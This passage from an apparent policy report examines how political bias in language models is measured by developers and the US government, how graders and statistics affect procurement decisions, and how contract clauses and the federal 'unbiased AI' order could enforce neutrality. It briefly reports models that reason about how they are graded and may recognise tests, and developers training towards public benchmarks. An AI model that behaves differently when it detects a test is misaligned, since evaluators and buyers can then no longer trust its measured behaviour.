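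This method suits a buyer who worries about public trust, since trust depends on what people perceive. However, people may perceive an accurate answer as slanted. If most of one party's voters believe that an election was stolen, a model that correctly names the winner will look biased to them, and a developer could improve the model's rating by making it hedge. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that most of their topics are trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve, and that people in both parties saw the slant. That is a good reply for their 30 questions, though they also caution that perception is only one of several criteria a company or policymaker might use. The models in the study are now several generations old, so its rankings are a poor guide to today's products.

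### OpenAI's slanted questions

OpenAI designed its October 2025 test to resemble real use more closely than a questionnaire does. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, which the company drew from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions with different political slants. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question is worded as a complaint about racist militarisation at the border, the neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and the charged conservative one is worded as a claim that the country is being invaded. The other two are a milder liberal question and a milder conservative one.

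Another model, GPT-5 thinking, reads each answer and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user did not ask for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

It then gives a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. GPT-4o did worse than the GPT-5 models on this test, but on the tracker it looked moderate while a later GPT-5 model looked far left. The two results do not conflict because the model versions differ, but a buyer could easily draw opposite conclusions from them.

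A score of 0.107 is hard to interpret because it could reflect a few badly biased answers or mild faults in many. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity do not score zero. The results by question type are more useful, particularly for an agency whose visitors are often angry. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

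OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 is about politics, one biased response in 10,000 amounts to one in every 100 political responses. The figure supports OpenAI's claim that users seldom encounter political bias, but it doesn't show that political answers are almost always free of it.

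### Anthropic's paired prompts

A paired-prompt test sends a model matching requests from opposing political sides and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The requests cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's would fail that pair.

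The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares both answers and has three options: answer A is better, answer B is better, or they are similarly helpful. The test uses the probability the grader assigns to each option, according to Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of 0.55, but not if it gives 0.45. The published score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

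In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The public also rated Google above OpenAI, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods have little in common. But Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could therefore be partly due to Claude's system prompt, which a contractor building on the bare model would not get by default.

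The percentage also doesn't show which side the failures favour. A model that fails 25 pairs out of 500 scores 95% whether all 25 favour the left or 13 favour the left and 12 the right. The grader's choices between A and B contain this information, so a buyer can ask for it.

Besides the main score, Anthropic reports how often models refuse and how often their answers acknowledge opposing perspectives. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of its answers. Anthropic presents this as a sign that a model considers counterarguments. However, the measure counts answers rated 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, where 5 means the answer is so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Someone who asked for a persuasive essay might regard a high figure as a defect.

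According to its September 2026 *System Card*, Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs to test Claude Mythos 5.1. Four of the six models scored 94% or more in 2025, so even then the test had little room to distinguish the best ones.

### Graders with a lean of their own

Automated grading makes large tests practical, but it makes one model's score depend on another model's judgement. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against others. It agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness in 92% of a sample of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

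Part of that agreement would arise by chance, because most pairs pass. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each grader passes 90% of pairs. Two graders who did so at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56. Anthropic reports 0.55 and calls this moderate agreement. It reasonably considers the rate of agreement between human graders a better benchmark than kappa when so many pairs pass. High agreement doesn't rule out a political lean that the graders share.

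The disagreement between graders was also partly systematic. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the gap was widest on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked, or when both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs. Whether a polite evasion counts as equal treatment is a value judgment, and in this case whoever chose the grader made it.

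Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found more direct evidence that models judge political text unevenly. The models they tested frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. They also correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that mistakes neutral text for left-leaning text would exaggerate a left lean in any test that labels one answer at a time.

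A paired test partly avoids this problem because the grader compares two answers without placing either on a spectrum. The result can still be skewed if the grader tends to rate one side's arguments as more convincing. Such a grader would fail a pair of equally good essays, and a model trained to satisfy it would write better essays for the side the grader undervalued. Anthropic's grader at least did not favour its own model family, since it scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than both Claude models. An agency can reduce the risk by using graders from several companies and having people with different political views check a sample, particularly the pairs on which the graders disagree.

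### Politics outside the United States

Anthropic's paired prompts come mostly from American politics, and the company does not claim that its results hold elsewhere. OpenAI also started with American English, but reports early signs that its five kinds of fault are consistent across regions. The faults may well be consistent even if the topics are not. A model can volunteer its opinions in any country, but a question about Democrats and Republicans has no counterpart in a parliament with ten parties, where a tester could form 45 pairs of opposing parties.

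In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) have models predict votes on parliamentary motions and compare the results with the parties' recorded votes. They also place models and parties on the same two axes, which come from a survey of experts on party positions. The method shows which party a model resembles. It has the same weakness as other forced choices, since a vote for or against a motion leaves no room for the balanced answer a chatbot might give a user.

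Even-handedness can also mean treating countries alike. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests this by changing the countries in scenarios about international conflicts and comparing a model's responses. Two Qwen3.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs of responses, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially reduced both models' bias scores. Much of their unevenness was therefore in whether they engaged with a scenario, which a test that graded only completed answers would have missed.

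### Tests for state narratives

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested how often Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party claims that it classes as inaccurate or misleading. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the first version of the test had 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which models answered in their own words.

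In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many of these narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives low underlying rates for both, with DeepSeek V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese and the American models at 2% to 3%. In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test in English alone would have made it look almost uncensored. These figures cannot be compared with the September ones because the November question set was larger.

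The method has an advantage over a general rating of slant because it checks answers against specific claims. But a low score shows only that a model does not repeat one government's claims. CAISI gave American models the same questions, which makes the comparison fair within that limit, but neither report measures how often any model repeats misleading claims by the US government. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the September report to announce that "American AI dominates", so outside replication would be useful. Other researchers, using different methods, have also found political suppression in DeepSeek.

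Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave a DeepSeek model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its final answers with the reasoning it displayed first. This comparison can reveal material the model produced and then left out, which a count of repeated claims would not detect. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, tested models with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in countries other than China. Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. Questions about China alone would not show that this messaging extends to answers about other countries.

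The results apply only to the version that the researchers tested. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model that other developers had derived from it described evidence of internment. An agency that buys a product based directly or indirectly on a Chinese model would therefore have to test the product itself.

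CAISI's more recent assessments do not include a narrative score. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards.

### Public tests and private tests

Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could check and improve the test, but publishing them also lets developers train models towards it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) shows that this takes little work. Its researchers generated 3,240 new pairs of prompts from the test's 60 broad categories and nine task types to make a small Llama model more even-handed. Their purpose was legitimate, and they planned to evaluate the model with the same paired-prompt method. A bidder could train a model the same way before competing for a government contract.

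Training towards a test is legitimate if it makes a model fairer to everyone, because the buyer then gets what it wanted. The consistency training by Phan and colleagues, described earlier, raised a model's score on Anthropic's pairs without using similar wording, which suggests that the improvement was more than memorisation. The danger is that a model learns to write matching essays on 150 familiar topics but behaves as before on others.

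Tests of capability illustrate the problem. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model matches American models about two months old. CAISI, which included some non-public tests, found it similar to one about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to produce that result. An agency measuring political lean could also keep some of its pairs secret and see whether a bidder's score drops on them. But a losing bidder could not inspect the secret pairs for slant. The agency could partly address this by publishing its rules for writing and grading the pairs, and by releasing the pairs themselves after the award. The Pentagon, which plans benchmarks for model objectivity, will also have to decide whether to keep some of its tests secret.

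Keeping a test secret may not be enough if a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that reason about how they will be graded, and warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The warning concerns alignment tests in general, but a model can probably recognise a neatly matched pair of political requests as a test.

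### Comparing two bidders

According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement, so agencies may increasingly have scores like these in front of them when they choose. Suppose two companies bid to supply the model for the benefits website. The agency runs 500 pairs on each and finds 475 even-handed for the first bidder and 470 for the second, or 95% and 94%. If p is the share that pass and n the number of pairs, the usual 95% interval is

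p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.95 ± 0.019

The first bidder's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93.1% to 96.9%, a range that includes the second bidder's score. The gap between the bidders is even less certain than either score. If each bidder answered a separate sample of pairs, the gap is one point plus or minus 2.8, so the second bidder might be the better one.

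Giving both bidders the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because the agency can concentrate on those where the verdicts differ, but it does not make the one-point lead statistically significant. In the best case for the first bidder, the verdicts differ on only five pairs and all five favor it. If each of those pairs were equally likely to favor either bidder, all five would favor the same one 1 time in 16, or 6.25%, which is still above the customary 5% threshold. With separate samples, the agency would need about 8,000 pairs per bidder to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 95% and 94%.

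These calculations assume that each pair adds independent information. Anthropic's test has nine pairs per topic, and a model that treats gun control unevenly in an essay may well do so in a joke. If results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,350 pairs give as much information as about 1,350 / (1 + 8 × 0.2) ≈ 520 independent ones, and the margin at 95% grows from 1.2 points to 1.9. Anthropic also says that scores may vary between runs by somewhat more than its reported intervals. The interval also leaves out error from the grader and from the choice of topics, neither of which shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

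NIST's guidance, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. Buyers also need to check whether a reported margin is a standard error or a 95% interval. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 lists a score of 75.3 ± 2.0 on one software test, where the 2.0 is a standard error, so the margin for a 95% interval is about twice as large.

The agency could fairly conclude that both bidders did well on these pairs, and that a third bidder with 66% did much worse. It could set a minimum score, treat every bidder above it as equal on this criterion, and choose among them on price or accuracy. The minimum should be well below the scores of acceptable models, because a model whose true rate was exactly 95% would fail a 95% minimum nearly half the time.

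The agency could not conclude that either model is politically neutral in general. Two models with the same score might lean in opposite directions, and both might decline to say who won an election, which would be even-handed but useless to the person asking. The score also would not apply to the finished chatbot, after the contractor adds a system prompt and the agency's handbook, or to the next version of the model.

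For the website, the agency would learn more from running its own test, if the contract allows it. It could ask the finished chatbot the same question about food assistance twice, once as a visitor who mentions a union meeting and once as a visitor who mentions a gun show, and check whether both get the same help. It should also check the answers against the eligibility rules, because a chatbot that wrongly discourages every visitor would still pass the first check.

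## The forms a value requirement can take in a contract

An agency that has measured a bidder's neutrality must then decide how to use the result. It can reject bidders below a minimum score, give higher scorers an advantage, or ignore the score when choosing and write a duty into the contract instead. Governments faced these choices long before they bought AI. McCrudden (2004), in *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes*, calls the use of government contracts for social ends "linkage" and describes its popularity in nineteenth-century Europe and North America, particularly to address labour standards and unemployment. McCrudden's *Buying Social Justice* (2007), a book on purchasing and equality, discusses the usual objections. Economists tend to call linkage inefficient, while lawyers tend to say that it conflicts with free competition and international economic law.

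Arrowsmith (2010), in *Horizontal Policies in Public Procurement*, also warns that each extra requirement gives officials more discretion and perhaps another way to favour a supplier. Some requirements cover only the work under the contract, such as a rule that a library's new computers must suit disabled users. Others cover the contractor's whole business, such as a rule on how it recruits all its staff, and these usually cost more and deter more bidders. A requirement about the contracted work can still affect the whole business, because a firm that has to make the government's supplies without pollution may need to change its entire factory. Similarly, a contractor can write a language model's system prompt for one agency, but a demand that only post-training can meet may change the model for every customer, unless the developer maintains a separate version.

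### Seven ways to write one requirement

Suppose the benefits agency also runs a health plan that pays for abortions only in the circumstances listed in its handbook, and visitors ask the chatbot whether the plan will cover one. The agency could write a requirement for these answers in at least seven forms.

| Form | Requirement for questions about abortion coverage |
|---|---|
| Output standard | The chatbot states the plan's current rule correctly and gives no opinion on whether abortion is right or wrong |
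| Conduct standard | Neither the contractor nor the developer intentionally trains or instructs the model to encourage or discourage abortion |
| Disclosure | The contractor hands over every training guideline, instruction and filter that it or the developer wrote specifically about abortion |
| Right to configure | The agency may write the instructions for these answers, and the contractor applies any change within one working day |
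| Right to test | The agency may put 200 coverage questions to the live chatbot at any time, and may suspend it if more than two answers misstate the rule |
| Ban on refusals | The chatbot does not decline a coverage question because of the contractor's or the developer's own policies |
| Exclusion by origin | The model comes from a developer based and controlled in the United States |

An agency checks compliance with an output standard by examining the model's answers, in tests before the award and in transcripts afterwards. The contractor bears the risk, because a wrong answer breaches the contract even if it results from weights that the contractor cannot change. BSA, a software industry association, objected to GSA's proposed clause on government data partly for this reason, arguing that firms which only supply someone else's model would probably be unable to comply. However, an output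 standard leaves contractors free to find the cheapest way of meeting it, an approach Arrowsmith recommends for social requirements in general. Output standards typically fail because their wording is vague. Anyone can check an answer about coverage against the handbook, but there is no similar reference for checking whether an answer is "objective". EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, warned with three other groups that undefined terms, combined with the government's own benchmarks, would give officials wide discretion to decide which models comply.

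Proving a breach of a conduct standard requires evidence of what the developer told its raters, what the contractor put in the system prompt, and why. A slant that nobody intended does not breach the standard, so the agency bears that risk. Such slants may well be common. In the experiments described earlier, ordinary advice in the style of a human resources consultant moved a model to the left on unrelated subjects. Even when somebody did intend the slant, the agency may never see the document that would prove it.

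Under a disclosure requirement, the contractor supplies the documents and a signed statement that they are complete. The contractor answers for anything it leaves out or misstates, but not for a slant it honestly disclosed, because the agency bought the model knowing about it. The federal memorandum of December 2025 relies mainly on this form, as Vought expects agencies to use vendors' disclosures to confirm that a model complies. Disclosure avoids the need to define neutrality in the contract, but it fails when the documents are too general (such as a model card that lists benchmark scores but doesn't cover abortion), when nobody at the agency reads them, or when the developer has not noticed the slant.

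A contractor can prove that the agency can configure the model by letting an official change an instruction and watch the answers change. The agency then bears the risk of its own instructions and the contractor bears the risk that the controls do not work, so each can blame the other when an answer goes wrong. The final version of GSA's clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, partly addresses this. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. Configuration typically fails because an instruction has effects its author did not foresee, as happened with Grok, or is too weak to override what the model learned in training.

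A right to test is easy for the contractor to honour, since it only has to provide access. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of the same clause, would have required tools for running the government's benchmarks automatically on the system in use. The results matter only if the contract attaches a consequence to them, in which case the contractor bears the risk of faults the tests find and the agency bears the risk of faults they miss. The right is worthless if the agency never uses it, and the agency could abuse it if the contractor cannot dispute a secret test. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe a reasonable compromise in the June draft, under which the government could keep its benchmarks secret until it cited bias as grounds for acting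 against a contractor.

An agency enforcing a ban on refusals needs the supplier's policies as well as the refused questions, because a model may also decline when it lacks the information to answer. The contractor bears the risk of a forbidden refusal. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the agency takes on more of the risk from harmful answers that the supplier's policy would have blocked. A model can satisfy the ban with an evasive answer. The March draft banned refusals based on suppliers' discretionary policies but did not require anyone to retrain the model, even though many refusals come from training. GSA dropped the ban in June.

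A rule that excludes AI by origin requires company records and a history of the model, including any older model it derives from. The contractor is responsible for a false declaration, while the agency bears the risk of all the model's answers to visitors. Such a rule makes sense against foreign control, and CAISI's results on state narratives give some reason for it. It is a poor proxy for most other values, since an American model can misstate the plan's abortion rule as easily as a foreign one. It can also exclude useful components. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed GSA's move from a flat ban on foreign AI towards screening by risk. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

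### Three faults under each form

The differences between the requirements become clear when something goes wrong. In one case, a chatbot falsely tells visitors that the plan never covers abortion, after the developer's raters rewarded caution on medical subjects. In another, the developer deliberately trained the chatbot to use one side's vocabulary, but its answers are factually correct. In the third, the chatbot declines the question and gives a telephone number because the developer's policy requires it.

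| Form | False answer by accident | Loaded wording on purpose | Refusal under a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output standard | Breach | Arguable, since wording may or may not amount to an opinion | Breach |
| Conduct standard | No breach | Breach, if the agency can prove intent | No breach, unless the policy aims to discourage abortion |
| Disclosure | No breach | Breach only if the contractor withheld the guideline | Breach only if the contractor withheld the policy |
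| Right to configure | Agency can add a correction | Agency can prescribe other words | Agency can try to override the refusal |
| Right to test | Suspension, if the test finds three such answers | No consequence | Arguable, since a refusal may not misstate the rule |
| Ban on refusals | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Exclusion by origin | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The false answer does the most harm, because a visitor may give up care that the plan would have paid for. Only the output standard makes the false answer itself a breach. The agency should start with an output standard for the coverage rule, add a right to test so that it learns of mistakes, and use disclosure for the wording, which is hard to define in advance.

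A breach must still have a consequence. Arrowsmith points out that ordinary remedies work badly for social conditions because a government can seldom prove a specific financial loss, and ending the contract brings cost and delay. South Africa addressed this problem by providing for specific penalties in its purchasing regulations. The benefits agency could likewise deduct a fixed sum for each month the chatbot fails the coverage test.

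### Strict duties and reasonable efforts

A contractor under a strict duty is in breach if it does not deliver the result, however hard it tried. A contractor under a duty of reasonable efforts is in breach only if it did less than a careful firm in its position would have done. If the chatbot misstates the coverage rule, a contractor with a strict duty must remedy the error at its own expense. A contractor with the weaker duty can answer that it tested the chatbot before launch, corrected the errors it found and followed up complaints, and if that is true, the agency bears the loss.

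A strict duty never to make a mistake is unrealistic for a language model. A chatbot that misstates the rule once in every 1,000 answers and gives 10,000 answers a year will make about ten mistakes a year. Its chance of making none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Careful bidders would raise their prices or stay away, leaving the agency with careless ones. A strict duty with a tolerance is more workable. If the contract allows two wrong answers in a test of 200, the same chatbot would fail only about once in 900 tests, while one that was wrong 5% of the time would nearly always fail.

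GSA's March draft required "commercial efforts" to meet the principles on unbiased AI, and its June draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance. Pullin and colleagues noted that under the June wording, a contractor could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to its supplier's commercial practices. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause returned to an efforts standard, requiring "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity. The contractor's records of its work now matter as much as the model's answers in proving compliance. This brings the output standard closer to a conduct standard, though one about care instead of intent. The government may still suspend the model at any time, so a contractor that made every reasonable effort can lose the work without breaching the contract.

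### Conditions and scored criteria

An agency can also use neutrality to choose between bidders. If neutrality is an eligibility condition, a bidder that doesn't meet it is excluded, however strong the rest of its bid is. If neutrality is a scored award criterion, the agency adds points for it to those for capability and price, so a cheaper or more capable bidder can win with a less neutral model.

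Arrowsmith advises using conditions for requirements that must be met whatever the cost. For example, a government would almost certainly exclude firms convicted of corruption rather than just give extra points to firms without convictions. By the same reasoning, stating the coverage rule correctly should be a condition, because a lower price does not compensate people who are wrongly told they have no cover. How evenly the chatbot handles wider questions about abortion is a matter of degree, so it is better suited to scoring. A government can also combine the two by setting a minimum for all bidders and giving extra points to those that exceed it.

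A much weaker option is to consider the social criterion only when bids are otherwise equal, which, as Arrowsmith observes, they rarely are. Northern Ireland did this in a pilot project that assessed bidders' plans for hiring unemployed people.

The purchasing method may determine which form a value requirement takes. *FAR Class Deviation 26-08*, a set of purchasing rules from the Department of Homeland Security, includes the approaches "Lowest Price Technically Acceptable" and "Tradeoff". Under the first, the agency takes the cheapest offer that meets its standards, so neutrality can only be pass or fail. Under the second, it may pay more for a better offer. Vought allows agencies to consider vendors' disclosures when comparing offers, provided the solicitation includes criteria for doing so.

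### A win by half a point

Suppose the benefits agency gives up to 90 points for capability and price and up to 10 for neutrality.

| | Capability and price (90) | Neutrality (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 85 | 4 | 89 |
| Bidder B | 80 | 9.5 | 89.5 |

Bidder B wins, although A scored higher on everything except neutrality. If B's true neutrality score is 8.9, just over half a point below the score it received, its total falls to 88.9 and A should have won.

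Half a point may represent very little evidence. Most good models pass nearly all the pairs in a paired-prompt test, so to tell them apart, an agency might give nothing for a pass rate of 90% and one point for each percentage point above it. With 200 pairs, A's 4 points would mean 188 passes and B's 9.5 points would mean 199. If the grader had failed B on one more pair, the bidders would have tied at 89. If it had failed B on two more, A would have won by 89 to 88.5. In the comparison of graders described earlier, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of pairs, which would be 16 of these 200.

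The weighting matters just as much. If the agency had given neutrality 9 points instead of 10 and scaled the other criteria up to a total of 91, A would have won by 89.5 to 89.4. No test can show whether 9 or 10 is right, so the agency has to choose the weight, and it should publish it before seeing the bids.

Scoring does at least show what the agency is paying for neutrality, which Arrowsmith counts among its main advantages. Suppose both bidders earned 45 of 50 points for capability, and the remaining 40 points depend on price by the formula

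price points = 40 × lowest price / bidder's price

A made the lowest offer and earned all 40 points for price. B earned 35, so its price was 40/35 of A's, or about 14% higher. If A bid $1 million, the agency is paying roughly $143,000 more for B's neutrality score. The weighting also limits this premium, because B could not have won with a price a third or more above A's, even if B had scored 10 for neutrality and A had scored zero.

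An eligibility condition has no such limit, and the result depends on where the agency sets the minimum. If the minimum is 3 points for neutrality, with no credit above it, both bidders qualify and A wins by 85 to 80. If the minimum is 5, A is excluded and B wins at any price the agency is willing to pay. If the minimum is 4, A would just qualify, and one more failed pair would exclude it even though it is the better offer.

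## The US federal rules on unbiased AI

The benefits agency cannot choose freely among these forms. Executive Order 14319 limits which language models it may buy, and a memorandum from the White House budget office specifies the documents it must collect. If it buys through GSA, the contract also includes a standard clause. All these rules come from the same two principles, but officials changed the wording at almost every step, which also changed the vendor's duties.

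### The reasons for the order

President Trump's case for the order, set out in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, begins with reliance. Americans will use AI to learn and to get information, so ideological biases built into a model can mislead a great many of them. The president names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies concerned. The order lists four practices under that name:

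- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent races or sexes
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex

Many supporters of diversity programmes would also object to a model that distorted facts or discriminated by race, though they would deny that DEI means doing either. The item on concepts is more controversial because scholars study several of these concepts, and an accurate answer may have to mention them.

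The president cites three incidents, each showing a different fault. Google's pictures of historical figures were inaccurate. Another model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races, so it did not treat races even-handedly. A third model answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The complaint about that answer concerns moral judgment more than accuracy, because the model ranked two values in a way that hardly anyone would defend.

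The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market, but it treats the government's own purchases differently. The case for this distinction is strong but limited. An agency that pays for a chatbot can insist on correct answers, and it has good reason to avoid partisan ones, since taxpayers of every party fund the service.

### What each sentence requires

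Federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The sentences that define these principles require neutrality in different senses.

| Wording in the order | Closest sense of neutrality | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" | Accuracy | The model's answers |
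| Priority for historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Accuracy | The model's answers |
| Acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Accuracy, with room for several views only where reliable sources conflict | The model's answers |
| "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Even-handedness | The model as a product |
| No manipulating of responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Aim | The purpose behind the answers |
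| Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" | Aim | The developer's conduct |
| Exception for judgments that the user prompted | Even-handedness | What the user asked for |
| Exception for judgments "readily accessible to the end user" | None; openness replaces neutrality | What the user can find out |

None of this wording requires silence, the midpoint of public opinion or neutrality of effect. It does not forbid refusals either.

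The sentence about developers covers only judgments they encode intentionally. If raters reward caution and the benefits chatbot ends up discouraging eligible people, nobody has intentionally encoded a judgment against welfare. It is less clear whether an accidental slant breaches the rest of the principle. An agency could argue that a slanted model is not a "neutral" tool, whatever caused the slant. A vendor could answer that "manipulate" implies a purpose, so the whole principle is about intention. The order defines neither "neutral" nor "ideological", so both readings are open.

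The exception for prompted judgments is easy to apply. If an official asks for a speech in favour of school vouchers, the model may write a one-sided speech. The exception for accessible judgments is more surprising, because it seems to let a vendor sell a deliberately slanted model as long as users can easily learn of the slant. Another part of the order supports this reading, because it directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A vendor could then offer something close to the openly partial models described earlier, although an agency would not have to buy one.

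A disclosure to the agency may not reach the end user. The order doesn't define that term either, but on the benefits website the end user is presumably the visitor. If a system card discloses a slant on page 60 but stays in the contracting officer's files, the visitor will not know about the slant.

### When truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

The president argues that ideology displaces truth, and so treats the two principles as supporting each other. They did for the historical pictures, where dropping the ideological instruction would have made the images more accurate. The order has no rule for cases in which the principles conflict.

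The order's list of DEI concepts could lead vendors to build models that withhold factual information users ask for. Suppose an official asks what research has found about unconscious bias in hiring. A truthful answer would report experiments in which employers called back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names, along with doubts about whether tests of unconscious bias predict how people behave. But a model that discusses the subject at length arguably incorporates one of the listed concepts, so a nervous vendor might train its model to avoid the topic. The sensible reading is that a model may describe the concept but should not treat it as an unquestioned premise. The order does not state that distinction, so vendors have to trust officials to draw it.

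Training can also bring the principles into conflict. In the experiments by Fulay and colleagues described earlier, reward models trained to score true statements higher also tended to score left-leaning statements higher. A developer who trains for truth may therefore unintentionally produce a model that looks partisan in a test. To remove the slant, the developer has to decide where the balance lies on each topic and deliberately train towards it. This makes a developer who corrects the slant more exposed under the ban on intentional encoding than one who leaves it alone. The developer who corrects it can fairly argue that aiming for balance is not a partisan judgment, but critics who would put the balance elsewhere may disagree.

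The order does resolve the conflict for persuasive writing. Truth-seeking applies to prompts for factual information or analysis, and a user who requests an essay arguing that an election was stolen is asking for neither. The user also prompted the judgment that the essay expresses. A model may therefore write the essay without breaching either principle, even though much of it would be false. A request for "an analysis showing that the election was stolen" is harder, because the user is asking for analysis but has already set the conclusion.

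### The memorandum and its documents

The order gave the budget office 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue guidance. Its director, Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04 three weeks after that deadline. The memorandum repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI", without explanation. The omission changes the text that agencies are most likely to copy into their contracts, but not the law, because the order still binds them. Without that example, the ban on manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" applies equally to progressive and conservative dogmas and does not single out either for officials to look for first.

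The memorandum also does not define neutrality. It has agencies collect documents and judge from them whether a model complies. The minimum set, listed earlier, consists mainly of things that large developers already publish, and none of them has to mention politics. The requirements are light because the order called for guidance that avoids over-prescription and lets vendors comply in different ways. This approach keeps the burden low and gives officials few chances to impose their own views, but an agency could collect all the required documents without learning anything about a model's political lean.

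An agency that wants to know more can request the enhanced documents. Besides the items described earlier, Vought suggests asking for:

- steps in training that affect whether answers are factual
- system prompts on how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- attempts by the vendor's own testers to provoke biased answers
- scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones, in several languages if necessary
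- features that make the model cite its sources
- filters, prompts or fine-tuning added by a vendor that did not develop the model

The memorandum gives a set of paired prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test. In practice, this points agencies towards measuring even-handedness rather than the developers' intentions that the order refers to, which agencies mostly cannot measure. Agencies may also weigh the principles according to the job. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, the memorandum notes, truth-seeking is likely to matter more than neutrality.

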